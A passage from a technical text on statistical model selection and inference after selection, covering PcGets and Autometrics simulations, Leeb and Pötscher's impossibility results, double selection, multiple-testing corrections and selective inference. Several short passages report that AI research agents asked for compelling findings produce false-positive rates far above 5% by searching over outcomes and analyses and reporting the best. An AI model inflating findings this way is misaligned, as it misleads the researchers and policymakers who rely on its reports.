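| 4 | 97.2 | 97.6 | 90.0 | 90.2 | 76.5 |
| 6 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 98.7 |

Without the first filter, PcGets found the relevant variables about as often as an analyst who knew the equation, so most of its failures to find weak variables came from the significance tests rather than the search. But at the 1% threshold, PcGets kept 1.9% of the irrelevant variables, nearly twice the nominal rate. With 1,000 observations and a 5% threshold, it kept 5.2%, so the excess arises mostly in small samples.

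The first filter brought the 1.9% down to 0.9%, but it also removed nearly half of the surviving variables with an expected t of 2. A block test averages over the block, so it can miss one real variable among useless ones. In a block of ten with nine pure noise variables, the tenth typically needs a t-statistic of about 3.2 for the block test to reject at the 5% level. PcGets later added a separate check on the largest t-statistic.

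### Gauge and potency

Castle and colleagues use the terms "gauge" and "potency" because the usual words for a test's error rates don't quite fit a selection procedure that combines many tests. Gauge is the share of irrelevant variables that a procedure keeps, averaged over many simulated datasets, and potency is the share of relevant variables that it keeps. They tested the 1-cut rule on 1,000 candidate variables and 2,000 observations. Ten of the candidates were relevant, with expected t-statistics from 2 to 6.5.

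At a 1% threshold, gauge was 1.01% and potency 81%. At 0.1%, gauge was 0.10% and potency 69%. These are almost exactly the rates for single tests on the correct equation. But with 990 irrelevant candidates, a gauge of 1% means that about ten of them are kept, along with about eight relevant ones, so more than half of the variables in the final equation are noise. The 0.1% threshold keeps about one irrelevant variable and seven relevant ones. So even when gauge is close to the threshold, how far to trust a selected variable also depends on how many irrelevant candidates there were.

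The 1-cut rule works only with uncorrelated variables, so a smaller experiment also compared it with Autometrics and found similar potency. With the diagnostic tests switched on, Autometrics' gauge was slightly above the nominal rate, by one to two percentage points when the real effects were strong. The program sometimes keeps an irrelevant variable only because removing it would make a diagnostic test fail.

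In further time-series experiments with up to 147 candidates and only 100 observations, gauge still stayed fairly close to the nominal rate. However, Autometrics had trouble with timing. It might keep a variable's value from three periods ago when the value from two periods ago was correct. The estimated total effect of a policy would then be about right, but its estimated timing would be wrong.

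### Correcting the coefficients that survive

Selection also exaggerates the surviving coefficients, as it did with the weak predictor in the stepwise simulations. A variable with an expected t of 2 survives a 1% threshold only when its t-statistic happens to be above about 2.58 (or, very rarely, below −2.58). Write c for the threshold, ψ for the expected t, and φ and Φ for the normal density and its cumulative probability. The average t-statistic among the survivors is then ψ + r(ψ, c), where

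r(ψ, c) = [φ(c − ψ) − φ(−c − ψ)] / [1 − Φ(c − ψ) + Φ(−c − ψ)].

For ψ = 2 and c = 2.58, r is about 1.2, so the surviving estimates are 60% too large on average. For ψ = 4, they are only 4% too large.

Since the analyst knows the threshold, they can use the formula to estimate ψ from the observed t-statistic. Castle and colleagues subtract r from the observed t-statistic to get a first guess at ψ, recalculate r from that guess, and subtract the new value from the observed t-statistic. They then shrink the coefficient by the same proportion as the t-statistic. An observed t of 3 becomes about 2.1, so the coefficient shrinks by 29%, while an observed t of 6 barely changes. In the experiment with 1,000 candidates, this correction roughly halved the average squared error for the irrelevant variables that survived selection, but made little difference for the relevant ones.

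This correction depends on knowing the selection rule. Someone who picked the variable after an informal search has no c to put into the formula. Even with a known rule, the correction adjusts the estimate but doesn't by itself produce a valid confidence interval. The statisticians Leeb and Pötscher have also disputed how far inference after selection can be repaired.

### What the simulations leave out

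The most obvious weakness is that the general model may omit something important. Castle and Hendry (2011), in *A Tale of 3 Cities*, accept that this is the most realistic case. They reply that an equation estimated directly from theory has the same problem, usually with more variables missing, and that selecting from an incomplete general model can give more accurate estimates than fitting an incomplete theory. If the theory is complete and correct, the researcher can keep its variables in the equation and search over the rest without making the estimates worse.

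These are good arguments for searching when the alternative is a small equation that someone has made up. They don't help much with the training programme for volunteers if nobody measured how eager each person was to work, because the regression can pass all five diagnostic tests while b still includes the effect of eagerness. In Hendry's terms, the search may have found the local data-generating process correctly, but that process describes only the variables in the dataset, and the answer to the ministry's question also depends on eagerness.

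A related complaint is that the simulations always include the true equation among the candidates. Granger and Timmermann (1999), in *Data mining with local model specification uncertainty*, agreed that the method does well when the search takes place close to the truth and the relationship is linear and stable. They expected worse results with real data than in the simulations because they thought real data would involve curved relationships, outliers and changing coefficients, and that researchers would not know the true process even roughly. Hoover and Perez conceded that the truth need not be among the candidates in practice, but for them the important question was whether the method would eventually find it as data accumulated.

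Indicator saturation and methods that search more variables than observations let researchers include outliers, shifts and curved terms among the candidates, which partly answers Granger and Timmermann's criticism. A longer list of candidates makes the general model less likely to miss a break or a curve, but it can't include a variable that nobody recorded. Hendry's 2024 claim that the criticisms of the method were "all now rebutted" therefore goes too far.

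Critics also worried about running the diagnostic tests repeatedly on the same data. Campos and colleagues answer that the tests check the general model once, and after that only stop the program from making a bad deletion. Spanos similarly defends diagnostic testing and looking at the data as legitimate ways to make the evidence more reliable. The simulations suggest that the repeated tests do a little harm. When Krolzig and Hendry raised the diagnostic threshold from 1% to 5%, with the selection threshold at 5%, the share of irrelevant variables kept rose from 6.9% to 8.1%. With five independent tests at 5%, at least one will reject a correct model 23% of the time, and each false rejection can block a good deletion.

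A bigger gap is that the measured error rates don't include the informal search a researcher does before the automatic one. When the general model fails its first tests in the simulations, PcGets uses a stricter threshold for the failed test or drops that test. A real researcher would change the general model and try again, and Krolzig and Hendry say that little is known about the consequences.

Other economists were more cautious about how widely to use the method. Pagan and Veall, in *Data mining and the econometrics industry*, thought it could be valuable but that it was too early to rule out other strategies. Castle, Qin and Reed, in *Using Model Selection Algorthims to Obtain Reliable Coefficient Estimates*, compared many selection algorithms in simulations and found that none was best in every setting. Results depended on how noisy the data were and what share of the candidate variables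 mattered. Keeping every candidate was the worst strategy overall, but it was the best when all of them were relevant. A researcher with real data doesn't know what share of the candidates is relevant, so can't be sure which algorithm to use.

Much of the favourable evidence also comes from people who built the software. Hendry co-wrote PcGets and most of the studies that evaluate it. Hoover, Perez and Turner provide some outside support, but they too tested the method mainly on simulated data.

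### Measuring the whole procedure

The most useful idea in this work is to measure a search procedure's error rates by simulation, which is worth doing whether or not PcGets is the best program. Nobody could calculate the error rates of a procedure that mixes variable selection, diagnostic tests and comparisons between models. Hoover and Perez instead treated the whole search as a single procedure, ran it on thousands of datasets where they knew the true model, and counted the mistakes. Krolzig and Hendry used the same approach to find that a nominal 1% error rate was really 1.9%.

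The count is meaningful only if the simulation includes every step that depends on the data. If a researcher looks at graphs, drops a few awkward observations and then starts Autometrics, the program's published gauge doesn't apply to the result. The gauge also describes only a single run. Frank Denton showed in 1985 that if many researchers each test one hypothesis on the same data and journals publish only the significant results, false findings can be as common as when one researcher tests all the hypotheses.

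The simulated data must also resemble the real problem. An easy experiment with only very large and very small effects can make different procedures look equally good, as it did in the exchange with Hansen.

Gunsilius and his co-authors made the same kind of measurement by giving research agents data with no effects, and found error rates far above 5%. A PcGets user who finds the measured error rate too high can lower the significance threshold and run the simulation again. An agent asked for a compelling finding has no such threshold, and its error rate may change with the wording of the request.

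## Why ordinary confidence intervals fail after selection

Simulations can measure how often a search keeps the wrong variables, but a ministry usually wants an estimate of one effect and an accurate measure of its uncertainty. Selection can make that measure wrong even when the analyst is only deciding whether to include a single control variable and never looks at the effect of interest while deciding.

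### The smallest example

Suppose 100 volunteers attend a training programme for different numbers of hours. The analyst wants to know how hours of training (x1) affect later earnings (y), and this time somebody has also recorded how motivated each person was (x2):

y = b1 × x1 + b2 × x2 + error

Motivated people attend more, so x1 and x2 have a correlation of 0.8. To keep the arithmetic simple, both variables have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the error is normal with a known standard deviation of 1. The true b2 is 0.25.

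The analyst fits the long regression, with both variables. If the t-statistic on motivation is between −1.96 and 1.96, the analyst drops motivation and reports the short regression, with training alone. Statisticians call the resulting estimate a pre-test estimator, because a preliminary test determines which regression it comes from. This is one step of backward elimination.

In the long regression, the standard error of each coefficient is 1/√(n(1 − ρ²)), where ρ is the correlation. Here that is 1/√36, or about 0.167. Motivation therefore has an expected t-statistic of 0.25/0.167 = 1.5, and the test drops it in about 68% of samples.

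In the short regression, the coefficient on training includes part of the effect of motivation. It is centred on b1 + ρ × b2, which is b1 + 0.2. Its standard error is 1/√n = 0.1, so the estimate is too high by two standard errors on average, while the 95% interval extends only 1.96 standard errors each way. In these samples the interval contains the true b1 about 48% of the time.

The analyst reports the long regression in the other 32% of samples. Its estimate of b1 would be unbiased if the analyst always reported it, but the analyst mostly keeps motivation when its estimated coefficient happens to be too high. Because training and motivation are positively correlated, the estimated coefficient on training is then too low, by about 0.15 on average. The confidence intervals from these samples contain the true b1 about 92% of the time.

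The final estimate thus follows a mixture of two distributions, one centred above the truth and the other below it, and a histogram of many such estimates has two humps. Overall coverage, the share of intervals that contain the truth, is 63%, just under the upper bound of 0.68 × 0.48 + 0.32, or about 65%. If training does nothing, the analyst will still report a significant effect 37% of the time. This is not p-hacking in the usual sense, because the test involved only motivation.

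The damage depends on how strong the dropped variable is:

| Expected t of motivation | Samples in which the test drops it | Coverage when dropped | Overall coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 95% | 93% |
| 1.5 | 68% | 48% | 63% |
| 2 | 48% | 24% | 61% |
| 3 | 15% | 2% | 83% |
| 4 | 2% | under 1% | 94% |

Dropping a useless variable does little harm, and the test almost never drops a strong one. The problem comes from variables whose coefficients are one to three standard errors in size, because the test can easily drop them and doing so biases the estimate. A higher correlation makes the problem worse. With a correlation of 0.95 and an expected t of 1.5, overall coverage is at most 33%.

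### More data does not remove the problem

The table omits sample size because the bias of the short regression, measured in standard errors, is the expected t multiplied by ρ/√(1 − ρ²), which does not depend on n for a given expected t and ρ. More volunteers help if b2 stays at 0.25. With 400, the expected t is 3 and coverage is 83%, and with 1,600 the problem is gone. But with 10,000 volunteers, a coefficient of 0.025 lowers coverage exactly as much as 0.25 did with 100.

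Statisticians therefore distinguish pointwise from uniform guarantees. Under a pointwise guarantee, coverage approaches 95% as the sample grows for each fixed pair (b1, b2), but the sample size at which the interval becomes reliable can depend on b2, which the analyst doesn't know. An analyst with one dataset needs a uniform guarantee, under which the lowest coverage over all possible pairs approaches 95% as the sample grows.

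The distinction matters most for consistent selection rules, such as the BIC, whose probability of choosing the right model approaches 1 as the sample grows. In large samples, the BIC keeps a variable if its t-statistic exceeds about √(log n), which is 2.1 for 100 observations, 3.0 for 10,000 and 3.7 for a million. The t-statistic of any fixed nonzero coefficient eventually exceeds this threshold because its expected size grows faster, in proportion to √n. *Model Selection and Inference* (Leeb and Pötscher, 2005) rejects as a myth the idea that an analyst with plenty of data can therefore treat the chosen model as if it had been known all along.

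In the training example, if motivation has an expected t of 2.5 and the BIC decides whether to keep it, coverage for b1 is at most 67% with 100 observations, 36% with 10,000 and 19% with a million. The BIC's cut-off rises with the sample size, which makes the rule consistent but also lets it discard variables whose coefficients are more and more standard errors from zero. Worst-case coverage therefore falls as data accumulate.

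A similar objection applies to shrinkage methods with the "oracle property". Fan and Li (2001) used this term for estimators that, in the limit, perform as well as if the analyst had known in advance which coefficients are zero. Leeb and Pötscher (2007), in *Sparse Estimators and the Oracle Property, or the Return of Hodges' Estimator*, call this "too good to be true" and compare it with an older estimator by Joseph Hodges. Hodges' estimator of the mean of n normal observations with variance 1 is the sample average if that average is further than n^(−1/4) from zero, and zero otherwise.

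With 10,000 observations, the cut-off is 0.1 and the standard error is 0.01. If the true mean is 0.05, the rule almost always reports zero, which is wrong by five standard errors, and its average squared error is 25 times that of the sample average. With 100 million observations and a true mean of 0.005, again half the cut-off, the ratio is 2,500. Yet for any fixed mean, the rule does at least as well as the sample average once there are enough observations.

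Leeb and Pötscher prove that if an estimator reliably identifies which coefficients are zero, its worst-case error, measured in standard errors, grows without limit as the sample size n increases. When the true coefficient is zero, such an estimator returns zero with a probability that approaches 1. A true coefficient of s/√n produces such similar data that, in large samples, the estimator almost always returns zero there too, and is then wrong by s/√n. Standard errors also shrink in proportion to 1/√n, so the error measured in standard errors is proportional to s, which can be any number.

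Leeb and Pötscher also reran a simulation that Fan and Li had used to promote SCAD, a relative of the lasso. The simulation had eight predictors, three with large coefficients and five with coefficients of exactly zero, which suited SCAD. When Leeb and Pötscher moved the true coefficients by amounts comparable to a standard error, SCAD could do worse than ordinary least squares. When they tuned it to find zeros, its worst-case performance relative to maximum likelihood got worse as the sample grew.

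### Why the interval can't simply be recalculated

Basing the interval on the two-humped distribution of the final estimate doesn't solve the problem, because the formula for that distribution, though known, contains b2, which the analyst doesn't know. With the 1.96 cut-off, the probability that the final estimate of b1 is at least 0.1 too high is about 18% if b2 is 0 and 57% if b2 is 0.25. The analyst can't reliably tell these two cases apart from the data, since the t-statistic on motivation is centred on 0 in the first and 1.5 in the second, with a standard deviation of 1 in both. Even the best rule for choosing between them, with equal error rates, would be wrong 23% of the time.

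Leeb and Pötscher (2007), in *Can One Estimate The Unconditional Distribution of Post-Model-Selection Estimators?*, turn this difficulty into a theorem. Write b̃1 for the estimate after selection and define

G(t) = Pr(√n (b̃1 − b1) ≤ t).

It is easy to construct estimators of G that converge to the right answer for each fixed true value. But any such estimator is off by more than some fixed amount, with probability approaching 1, at some true values that lie within a distance of order 1/√n of one another. For estimators of any kind, the worst-case probability of a substantial error in large samples is at least about one half. The proof uses the same reasoning as the example. Two nearby true values generate almost indistinguishable data but quite different distributions of b̃1, so an estimator that is accurate at one must be inaccurate at the other.

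Resampling doesn't get round this. The bootstrap draws many artificial samples from the original one and repeats the analysis on each. After a selection rule with a fixed cut-off, the standard bootstrap typically fails even for a fixed truth. Taking smaller subsamples can solve that, but the theorem covers every method of estimating G, including those that use random draws. (The same limit applies to rerunning a research agent on resampled data.)

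Some statisticians would say that only samples that led to the same model matter, so the relevant distribution is conditional on the test having dropped motivation from the model. Leeb and Pötscher (2006), in *Can one estimate the conditional distribution of post-model-selection estimators?*, prove a similar impossibility result for that distribution.

If the variable of interest is uncorrelated with the controls under selection, however, dropping a control doesn't bias the estimate, and the usual distribution is approximately right. Assigning places on the programme by lottery removes the correlation in large samples. An analyst of the lottery trial can therefore let software select the controls with little risk to b, as long as it doesn't select them by their effect on b.

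Analysts can't get the same protection by transforming the variables of an observational study. If they replace motivation with the part that training doesn't predict, the coefficient on training is the same whether or not motivation stays in the regression, but it now estimates b1 + 0.2. If they instead replace training with the part that motivation doesn't predict, the coefficient always equals the one from the long regression, so no selection has taken place.

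### How far the theorems reach

Leeb and Pötscher proved their main results for linear regression with normal errors. The results cover selection rules such as the AIC, fixed cut-offs, and a simple form of general-to-specific selection that tests variables in a set order. They explain why the results should extend to most standard models, including nonlinear ones. PcGets is more complicated than anything they analysed, but its decision about a borderline variable still rests largely on a significance test, so it very probably has the same weakness. For consistent rules such as the BIC, they had proved only in a simple special case that the distribution cannot be estimated, but they expected this to hold more widely.

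These results concern worst cases and don't imply that a particular published interval is wrong. Ordinary intervals may still work for an analyst whose controls are all either useless or very strong. The results make it harder to construct valid intervals after selection, but Leeb and Pötscher say explicitly that they don't rule them out. An interval can be valid even if the exact distribution of the estimate is unknown, for instance if it is wide enough for the worst case. Statisticians have since developed several methods that restore validity.

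The low coverage also depends on treating the true b1 as the target. When motivation is dropped, the target could instead be defined as the population coefficient in the short regression, which is b1 + 0.2. The ordinary intervals in the example then cover their target about 94% of the time. *On Various Confidence Intervals Post-Model-Selection* (2014) reports comparisons of this kind, in which coverage falls only moderately short of the nominal level. The new target is reasonable for describing how earnings vary with training, but the ministry wanted to know how the training affects earnings.

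### Replies, and what they are worth

Hendry's school relies on strict thresholds and its own bias correction. Hendry and Krolzig argue that such corrections can make selection "non-distortionary", with nearly unbiased estimates and standard errors close to the true ones. In the training example, however, moving from a 5% to a 1% threshold makes the test drop motivation in 86% of samples, which limits coverage for b1 to at most 56%. The AIC's looser cut-off, a t-statistic of about 1.4, raises that limit to 76%. A threshold that works well for finding relevant variables can therefore give poor coverage for a particular coefficient.

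The bias correction doesn't help here either. It applies to coefficients that passed a test, but the coefficient on training was never tested, and in most samples motivation has been dropped, so it has no coefficient to correct. Castle and colleagues derived the correction for uncorrelated variables, where dropping one variable doesn't change the others' coefficients.

In Krolzig and Hendry's simulations, PcGets chose variables about as well as an analyst who started from the correct equation and dropped the variables that weren't significant. The analyst in the training example follows the same procedure, and the resulting intervals have 63% coverage. Matching that analyst's choice of variables is therefore little evidence that the final intervals are right.

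Hendry and Johansen (2015), in *Model Discovery and Trygve Haavelmo's Legacy*, offer a better-targeted defence of keeping the theory's variables and searching only over the rest. They first remove from each of the other candidates whatever the theory variables predict. If those candidates are irrelevant, selection then has no effect on the distribution of the estimated coefficients on the theory variables. This guarantee doesn't apply to the training example, because motivation is relevant. For that case they repeat the school's argument that searching is better than trusting an incomplete theory, provided that the general model contains the true one. The example supports this, since always leaving motivation out gives 48% coverage and testing it first gives 63%.

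The worst biases shrink as the sample grows, but the confidence interval shrinks at the same rate. These biases are around 0.2 with 100 volunteers and around 0.02 with 10,000. An error of 0.02 may be too small to change any decision if only sizeable effects matter, and it is little cause for worry in a forecast or a rough estimate. But an analyst with 10,000 volunteers whose estimate is off by 0.02 will also report a margin of about 0.02, and may well call a nonexistent effect significant.

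Others assume that every coefficient is either zero or large, in which case selection has almost no effect on coverage. The data can't confirm this assumption where it's needed. An observed t-statistic of 1.5 is compatible with an expected t anywhere from about −0.5 to 3.5, which includes the whole range where coverage is poor. Weak effects are also common in social data, and in a large study with 20 weak controls, selection could drop any of the 20, including ones that matter.

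When the aim is to estimate a particular effect, the simplest answer is to avoid selecting controls at all. Hansen, in *Challenges for Econometric Model Selection*, argues that econometricians should judge a model by its purpose and build uncertainty about models into their inferences. Here the purpose is to estimate the effect of training, which favours reporting the long regression whatever the t-statistic on motivation. Its interval covers b1 95% of the time for every value of b2. That interval is two-thirds wider than the short regression's, but the short regression's extra precision is real only if motivation has no effect. To get an equally narrow interval from the long regression, the analyst would need nearly three times as many volunteers.

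If an employment office has 2,000 applicants and records 20 facts about each, an analyst can easily include all 20 facts in a model. With only 200 applicants, the analyst can't keep everything if the model also allows for curves and interactions, because the 20 facts, their squares and their pairwise products make 230 terms, which is more than the number of applicants. The analyst then has to leave something out or find another way to estimate the effect.

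## Corrections that keep inference valid after selection

Several statistical methods keep error rates valid after a search. They differ mainly in how much the analyst must know about the search, which largely determines whether they can work for a research agent. The narrowest case is the study with 200 applicants and 230 possible terms, where the analyst has already fixed the outcome and the effect of interest and only has to decide which controls to keep.

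### Protecting one effect while software picks the controls

The analyst with 100 volunteers tested only whether motivation predicted earnings, and therefore often dropped it even though it was strongly correlated with training. The resulting bias is the product of motivation's relation to earnings and its relation to training, so dropping a control causes no bias if either relation is zero.

Alexandre Belloni, Victor Chernozhukov and Christian Hansen proposed a method in 2014, double selection, that checks both relations:

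1. Run a lasso that predicts the outcome from the candidate controls.
2. Run another lasso that predicts the training from the same controls.
3. Regress the outcome on the training and every control that either lasso kept, and use the ordinary standard errors.

In the example, motivation predicts training with a t-statistic of about 13, so it stays in the equation even when the data barely show its effect on earnings. The interval for b1 then contains the true value about 95% of the time instead of 63%.

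Double selection drops a control only if it looks weak in both regressions. With 10,000 volunteers, this means the control's relation in each regression is roughly 0.03 or less. Leaving it out therefore causes a bias of at most about 0.03 × 0.03, or 0.001, which is small compared with the standard error of at least 0.01.

Such small biases add up if many controls matter a little, so the method assumes sparsity, meaning that a small number s of controls must account for nearly all of what the full list can predict. Formally, s² log²(p)/n must approach zero as the sample size n grows, where p is the larger of n and the number of candidate controls. With three important controls among 230, this quantity is about 1.3 for 200 applicants, which is not close to zero, and about 0.04 for 20,000 applicants.

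Debiased machine learning, which Chernozhukov and colleagues set out in 2018, allows any prediction algorithm in place of the lasso. The analyst divides the people into, say, five groups and uses four of them to fit two models, one predicting the outcome from the controls and the other predicting the training from the controls. In the fifth group, the analyst subtracts each prediction from the actual value. The analyst repeats this until each group is held out once, then regresses what is left of the outcome on what is left of the training. The slope is the estimated effect.

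Errors in the two models do harm mainly when they occur together, so their product must shrink faster than 1/√n. This happens if each error shrinks faster than n^(−1/4). With 10,000 people, n^(−1/4) is 0.1, which is much easier to reach than the 0.01 given by 1/√n.

A researcher can give an agent the outcome, the training variable and the list of controls, and tell it to run one of these procedures, so that the selection follows a known rule. But the procedures correct only for the choice of controls. If an agent runs double selection on all 18 outcomes and reports the best result, nothing corrects for its search over outcomes. The same problem arises if it tries five algorithms and keeps the one with the largest effect. Neither method can adjust for eagerness that nobody recorded.

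### Correcting for every result that could have been reported

If the analyst may also choose the outcome or the subgroup, the simplest remedy is to require stronger evidence from every test that could have been reported. With m such tests, the Bonferroni correction requires a p-value of at most 0.05/m. The chance of at least one false positive can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, which is m × 0.05/m = 0.05, however closely the tests are related.

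For the 18 outcomes in the employment trial, the threshold is 0.0028, or a t-statistic of about 2.99. A test named in advance had an 80% chance of detecting the simulated effect, and the stricter threshold lowers that chance to 42%.

Sture Holm's 1979 version gives the same guarantee and never yields fewer significant results. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. If the three smallest of the 18 p-values are 0.001, 0.0029 and 0.02, only 0.001 is significant under Bonferroni. Under Holm, 0.0029 is also significant, because it is below 0.05/17, or about 0.00294.

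The number m must count everything the analyst might have reported. Suppose an analyst looks at charts of 18 independent outcomes, tests the three that look strongest and divides 0.05 by three. If there are no real effects, the chance of at least one false positive is about 26%. Gunsilius and colleagues point out that agents make a similar mistake when they correct for a family of analyses they defined after seeing the data.

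Berk, Brown and colleagues (2013), in *Valid post-selection inference*, worked out this kind of protection for regressions with p candidate predictors. They treat the coefficient on schooling in an equation with past earnings as a different quantity from the coefficient on schooling alone. Each predictor appears in 2^(p−1) equations, so there are p × 2^(p−1) coefficients in all, or about 10.5 million with 20 predictors. Their confidence interval is

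estimate ± K × standard error,

where K replaces the usual 1.96. To find K, take the error in each of the 10.5 million estimates, measured in standard errors, and note the largest. K is the value that this largest error stays below in 95% of datasets. Whichever equation the analyst picks, its errors can't exceed the largest of all, so the intervals are valid for any method of choosing. The analyst can even change their mind halfway through or choose by eye.

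K depends on how the predictors are correlated. It is smallest when they are uncorrelated, because each predictor then has the same coefficient in every equation and only p distinct coefficients remain. In that case K grows like √(2 log p), and with 20 predictors it is about 3.0. If every pair of predictors is equally correlated, K grows at most twice as fast.

In the worst case, K grows in proportion to √p. Berk and colleagues constructed predictors for which K approaches 0.64√p and proved that it can't exceed about 0.87√p in large problems. With 1,000 predictors, the worst case is between 20 and 27, compared with 3.7 for √(2 log p). Limiting the equations to a fixed small number of predictors reduces the growth to the order of √(log p), according to *Rank-Extreme Association of Gaussian Vectors and Low-Rank Detection* (2013).

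An analyst who searches all the equations for the single most significant coefficient needs the full K, even though intervals this wide may look overcautious. An agent asked for the most compelling finding has reason to run the same search.

The researchers could compute K exactly only for up to about 20 predictors, and they assumed normal errors with constant variance. *Valid Post-selection Inference in Assumption-lean Linear Regression* (2018) extends the approach to weaker assumptions and finds the intervals by resampling.

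The guarantee also covers only the coefficient in the chosen equation, which is b1 + 0.2 when the analyst with 100 volunteers drops motivation. Only two equations in that example contain training, so K is about 2.2, and the intervals contain b1 itself in about 70% of samples, little better than 63%. Berk and colleagues say they have in mind equations that describe associations, not causes.

For an agent, the main obstacle is that somebody must fix the family of analyses before the agent sees the data. A researcher could allow 18 outcomes, seven subgroups and 16 lists of controls, which makes 2,016 analyses. The Bonferroni threshold is then a t-statistic of about 4.2, and the chance of detecting the simulated effect falls to 8%. A constant that allowed for the overlap between the analyses would reduce power less. But an agent can also recode a variable, remove outliers or switch estimators,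 and the correction doesn't cover the resulting analyses unless the researcher included them in the family.

### Judging a result by the rule that selected it

Simultaneous methods control the error rate across all datasets, so they can still have a high error rate in the datasets where the search went wrong. *Inference conditional on selection* (Neufeld, Perry and Witten, 2026) illustrates this with a simulation in which one candidate has a true effect of four standard errors and the others have none. The candidates could be training programmes, for example, with a ministry funding whichever looks best.

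Bonferroni intervals with a nominal coverage of 90% contained the chosen programme's true effect in 98% of all datasets. Coverage was 100% when the ministry funded the right programme but 81% when it funded a useless one, so the ministry would be overconfident only when it had made a mistake.

Conditional selective inference instead requires the stated error rate to hold among the datasets that lead to the same selection. Fithian, Sun and Taylor (2014), in *Optimal Inference After Model Selection*, put the principle this way: "The answer must be valid, given that the question was asked." In their example, scientists pursue only estimates more than one standard error from zero and test them at the usual 5% level. Among the null effects they test, the false-positive rate is about 16%. Raising the cut-off from 1.96 to 2.41 brings it back to 5%.

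The calculation is short. Let Z be an estimate divided by its standard error, and let θ be the true effect in the same units, so that Z is normal with mean θ and standard deviation 1. Suppose the analyst reports the estimate only if Z exceeds a cut-off c. The reported values then follow a truncated normal distribution, which is the part of the normal curve above c, rescaled so that its total probability is 1. For any z above c,

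Pr(Z > z | Z > c) = [1 − Φ(z − θ)] / [1 − Φ(c − θ)].

Setting θ to zero in this probability gives the corrected p-value. A 95% confidence interval contains every θ for which the probability lies between 0.025 and 0.975.

The lottery trial of the training programme gave a gap of 5 points, or 2.24 standard errors. If the analyst would have reported this gap only when Z was above 1.96, the one-sided p-value rises from 0.0125 to 0.0125/0.025, or 0.50. The table shows how the correction depends on the distance from the cut-off. Its intervals are in standard errors.

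| Reported Z | Ordinary one-sided p | Corrected p | Ordinary 95% interval | Corrected 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.24 | 0.013 | 0.50 | 0.3 to 4.2 | −11.0 to 3.9 |
| 3 | 0.0013 | 0.054 | 1.0 to 5.0 | −0.8 to 4.9 |
| 4 | 0.00003 | 0.0013 | 2.0 to 6.0 | 1.7 to 6.0 |

The trial's interval of 0.6 to 9.4 percentage points becomes roughly −25 to 8.6. The lower end is so low because a very harmful programme would hardly ever produce a Z above 1.96, but when it did, Z would almost always be just over that threshold. The reported value therefore can't rule out such a programme. Kivaranovic and Leeb proved in 2021 that intervals of this kind can have infinite expected length.

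Choosing the largest of several results has the same effect, with the runner-up as the cut-off. Assuming the outcomes are independent, if employment has a Z of 2.8 and the runner-up has 1.0, the corrected p-value for employment is 0.016. If the runner-up has 2.7, the p-value rises to 0.74. In that second case, the analyst can be fairly sure that at least one of the effects is real but still has almost no evidence of an effect on employment.

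Jason Lee, Dennis Sun, Yuekai Sun and Jonathan Taylor worked out the correction for the lasso in 2016. With uncorrelated predictors, the lasso keeps every coefficient whose ordinary estimate is beyond a fixed cut-off in either direction, so the formula above needs only a second tail. When predictors are correlated, whether the lasso keeps one variable also depends on the others. Lee and his co-authors showed that the lasso selects a particular set of variables, with particular coefficient signs, exactly when the outcomes satisfy a list of linear inequalities. If the analyst holds the rest of the data fixed, these inequalities reduce to a lower and an upper limit for the estimate under test.

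Holding the rest of the data fixed also avoids Leeb and Pötscher's impossibility results, because the conditional method does not need to estimate a distribution that depends on unknown coefficients, such as the one on motivation. It fixes the parts of the data that carry information about the other coefficients, so the distribution of what remains depends only on the coefficient being tested. This discards information, which is another reason the intervals are wide.

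Adding a little random noise to the data before selection shortens the confidence intervals considerably, because it makes the sharp cut-off gradual. But the analyst must still be able to write down the selection rule, and Neufeld and colleagues say that a parameter chosen by ad hoc, unrecorded exploration is unlikely to meet this requirement. Statisticians also usually need a new derivation for each rule. An agent may record every step, but the correction depends on what the agent would have done with other datasets, and its log only shows what it did with one.

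### Learning the rule by rerunning the search

If nobody can write the rule down, a computer may still be able to learn it. Markovic, Taylor and Taylor (2019), in *Inference after black box selection*, start from the fact that the distribution of an estimate after selection is proportional to

φ(x) × s(x),

where φ(x) is the ordinary normal curve around the true effect and s(x) is the probability that the algorithm selects this variable when the estimate is x. In the example with a cut-off, s(x) is 0 below the cut-off and 1 above it. For a complicated algorithm, s(x) is some unknown curve.

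The method estimates how the probability of selecting a variable depends on the estimate of interest. It changes the data so that only that estimate moves, while everything statistically independent of it stays as observed. It runs the selection algorithm at many values of the estimate, records whether the variable is selected, and fits a curve to the results. Multiplying the estimate's normal curve by the fitted curve gives corrected p-values and intervals. Markovic and colleagues used this method on procedures that repeat the lasso on many random subsamples and keep the variables selected often, which earlier conditional methods couldn't handle.

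Liu, Markovic-Voronov and Taylor (2022), in *Black-box Selective Inference via Bootstrapping*, generate the new datasets by drawing rows from the original with replacement. They then train a classifier, such as a neural network, to predict from a few summary statistics whether the algorithm will make the same selection. This lets them correct results from an experimenter who keeps adding data and testing until the result is significant. They exclude choices made by human researchers because a researcher can't repeat the selection on thousands of new datasets.

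An agent can be run again, so it seems to meet the requirement, but the summary statistics are a problem. Both methods assume that the data influence the selection only through a short list of numbers that are approximately jointly normal with the estimate. The lasso satisfies this assumption because, once the predictors are fixed, its choice depends only on the sum of products between each predictor and the outcome, so 20 predictors give 20 numbers.

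An agent that opens the files can react to almost anything in them. It might notice that 40 people have earnings of 999,999 and remove them, or see in the codebook that the debt question changed halfway through the survey and switch to another outcome. It might find that many men skipped the follow-up and analyse only the women. None of this appears in the 20 sums. Gunsilius and colleagues conclude that no summary short of the dataset itself is sure to capture what drove an agent's choice.

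A longer list of summaries doesn't solve the problem, because the classifier would have to learn from a limited number of runs how the choice depends on hundreds of features. Each run of an agent takes minutes and costs money, while a lasso takes a fraction of a second. Some of the features, such as a note in a codebook, aren't numbers.

Liu and Panigrahi's *Flexible Selective Inference with Flow-based Transport Maps* (2025) doesn't need the short summary, but the analyst must be able to simulate complete datasets under the null hypothesis. The hypothesis that training has no effect on employment doesn't specify how debts, missing answers and odd codes are distributed, and an agent may respond to any of them. Gunsilius and colleagues instead build on Sood's *Selective inference is easier with p-values* (2024) and rerun the agent to correct the p-value of its chosen analysis. A valid p-value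 has a known distribution when there is no effect, whatever the rest of the data look like.

### Searching one part of the data and testing on another

Data splitting requires no knowledge of how the search was done. The analyst divides the sample at random, searches one part by any method, chooses one analysis and runs it once on the other part. Because the second part played no role in the choice, the ordinary p-value and confidence interval are valid. Statisticians usually trace the idea to a 1975 paper by David Cox.

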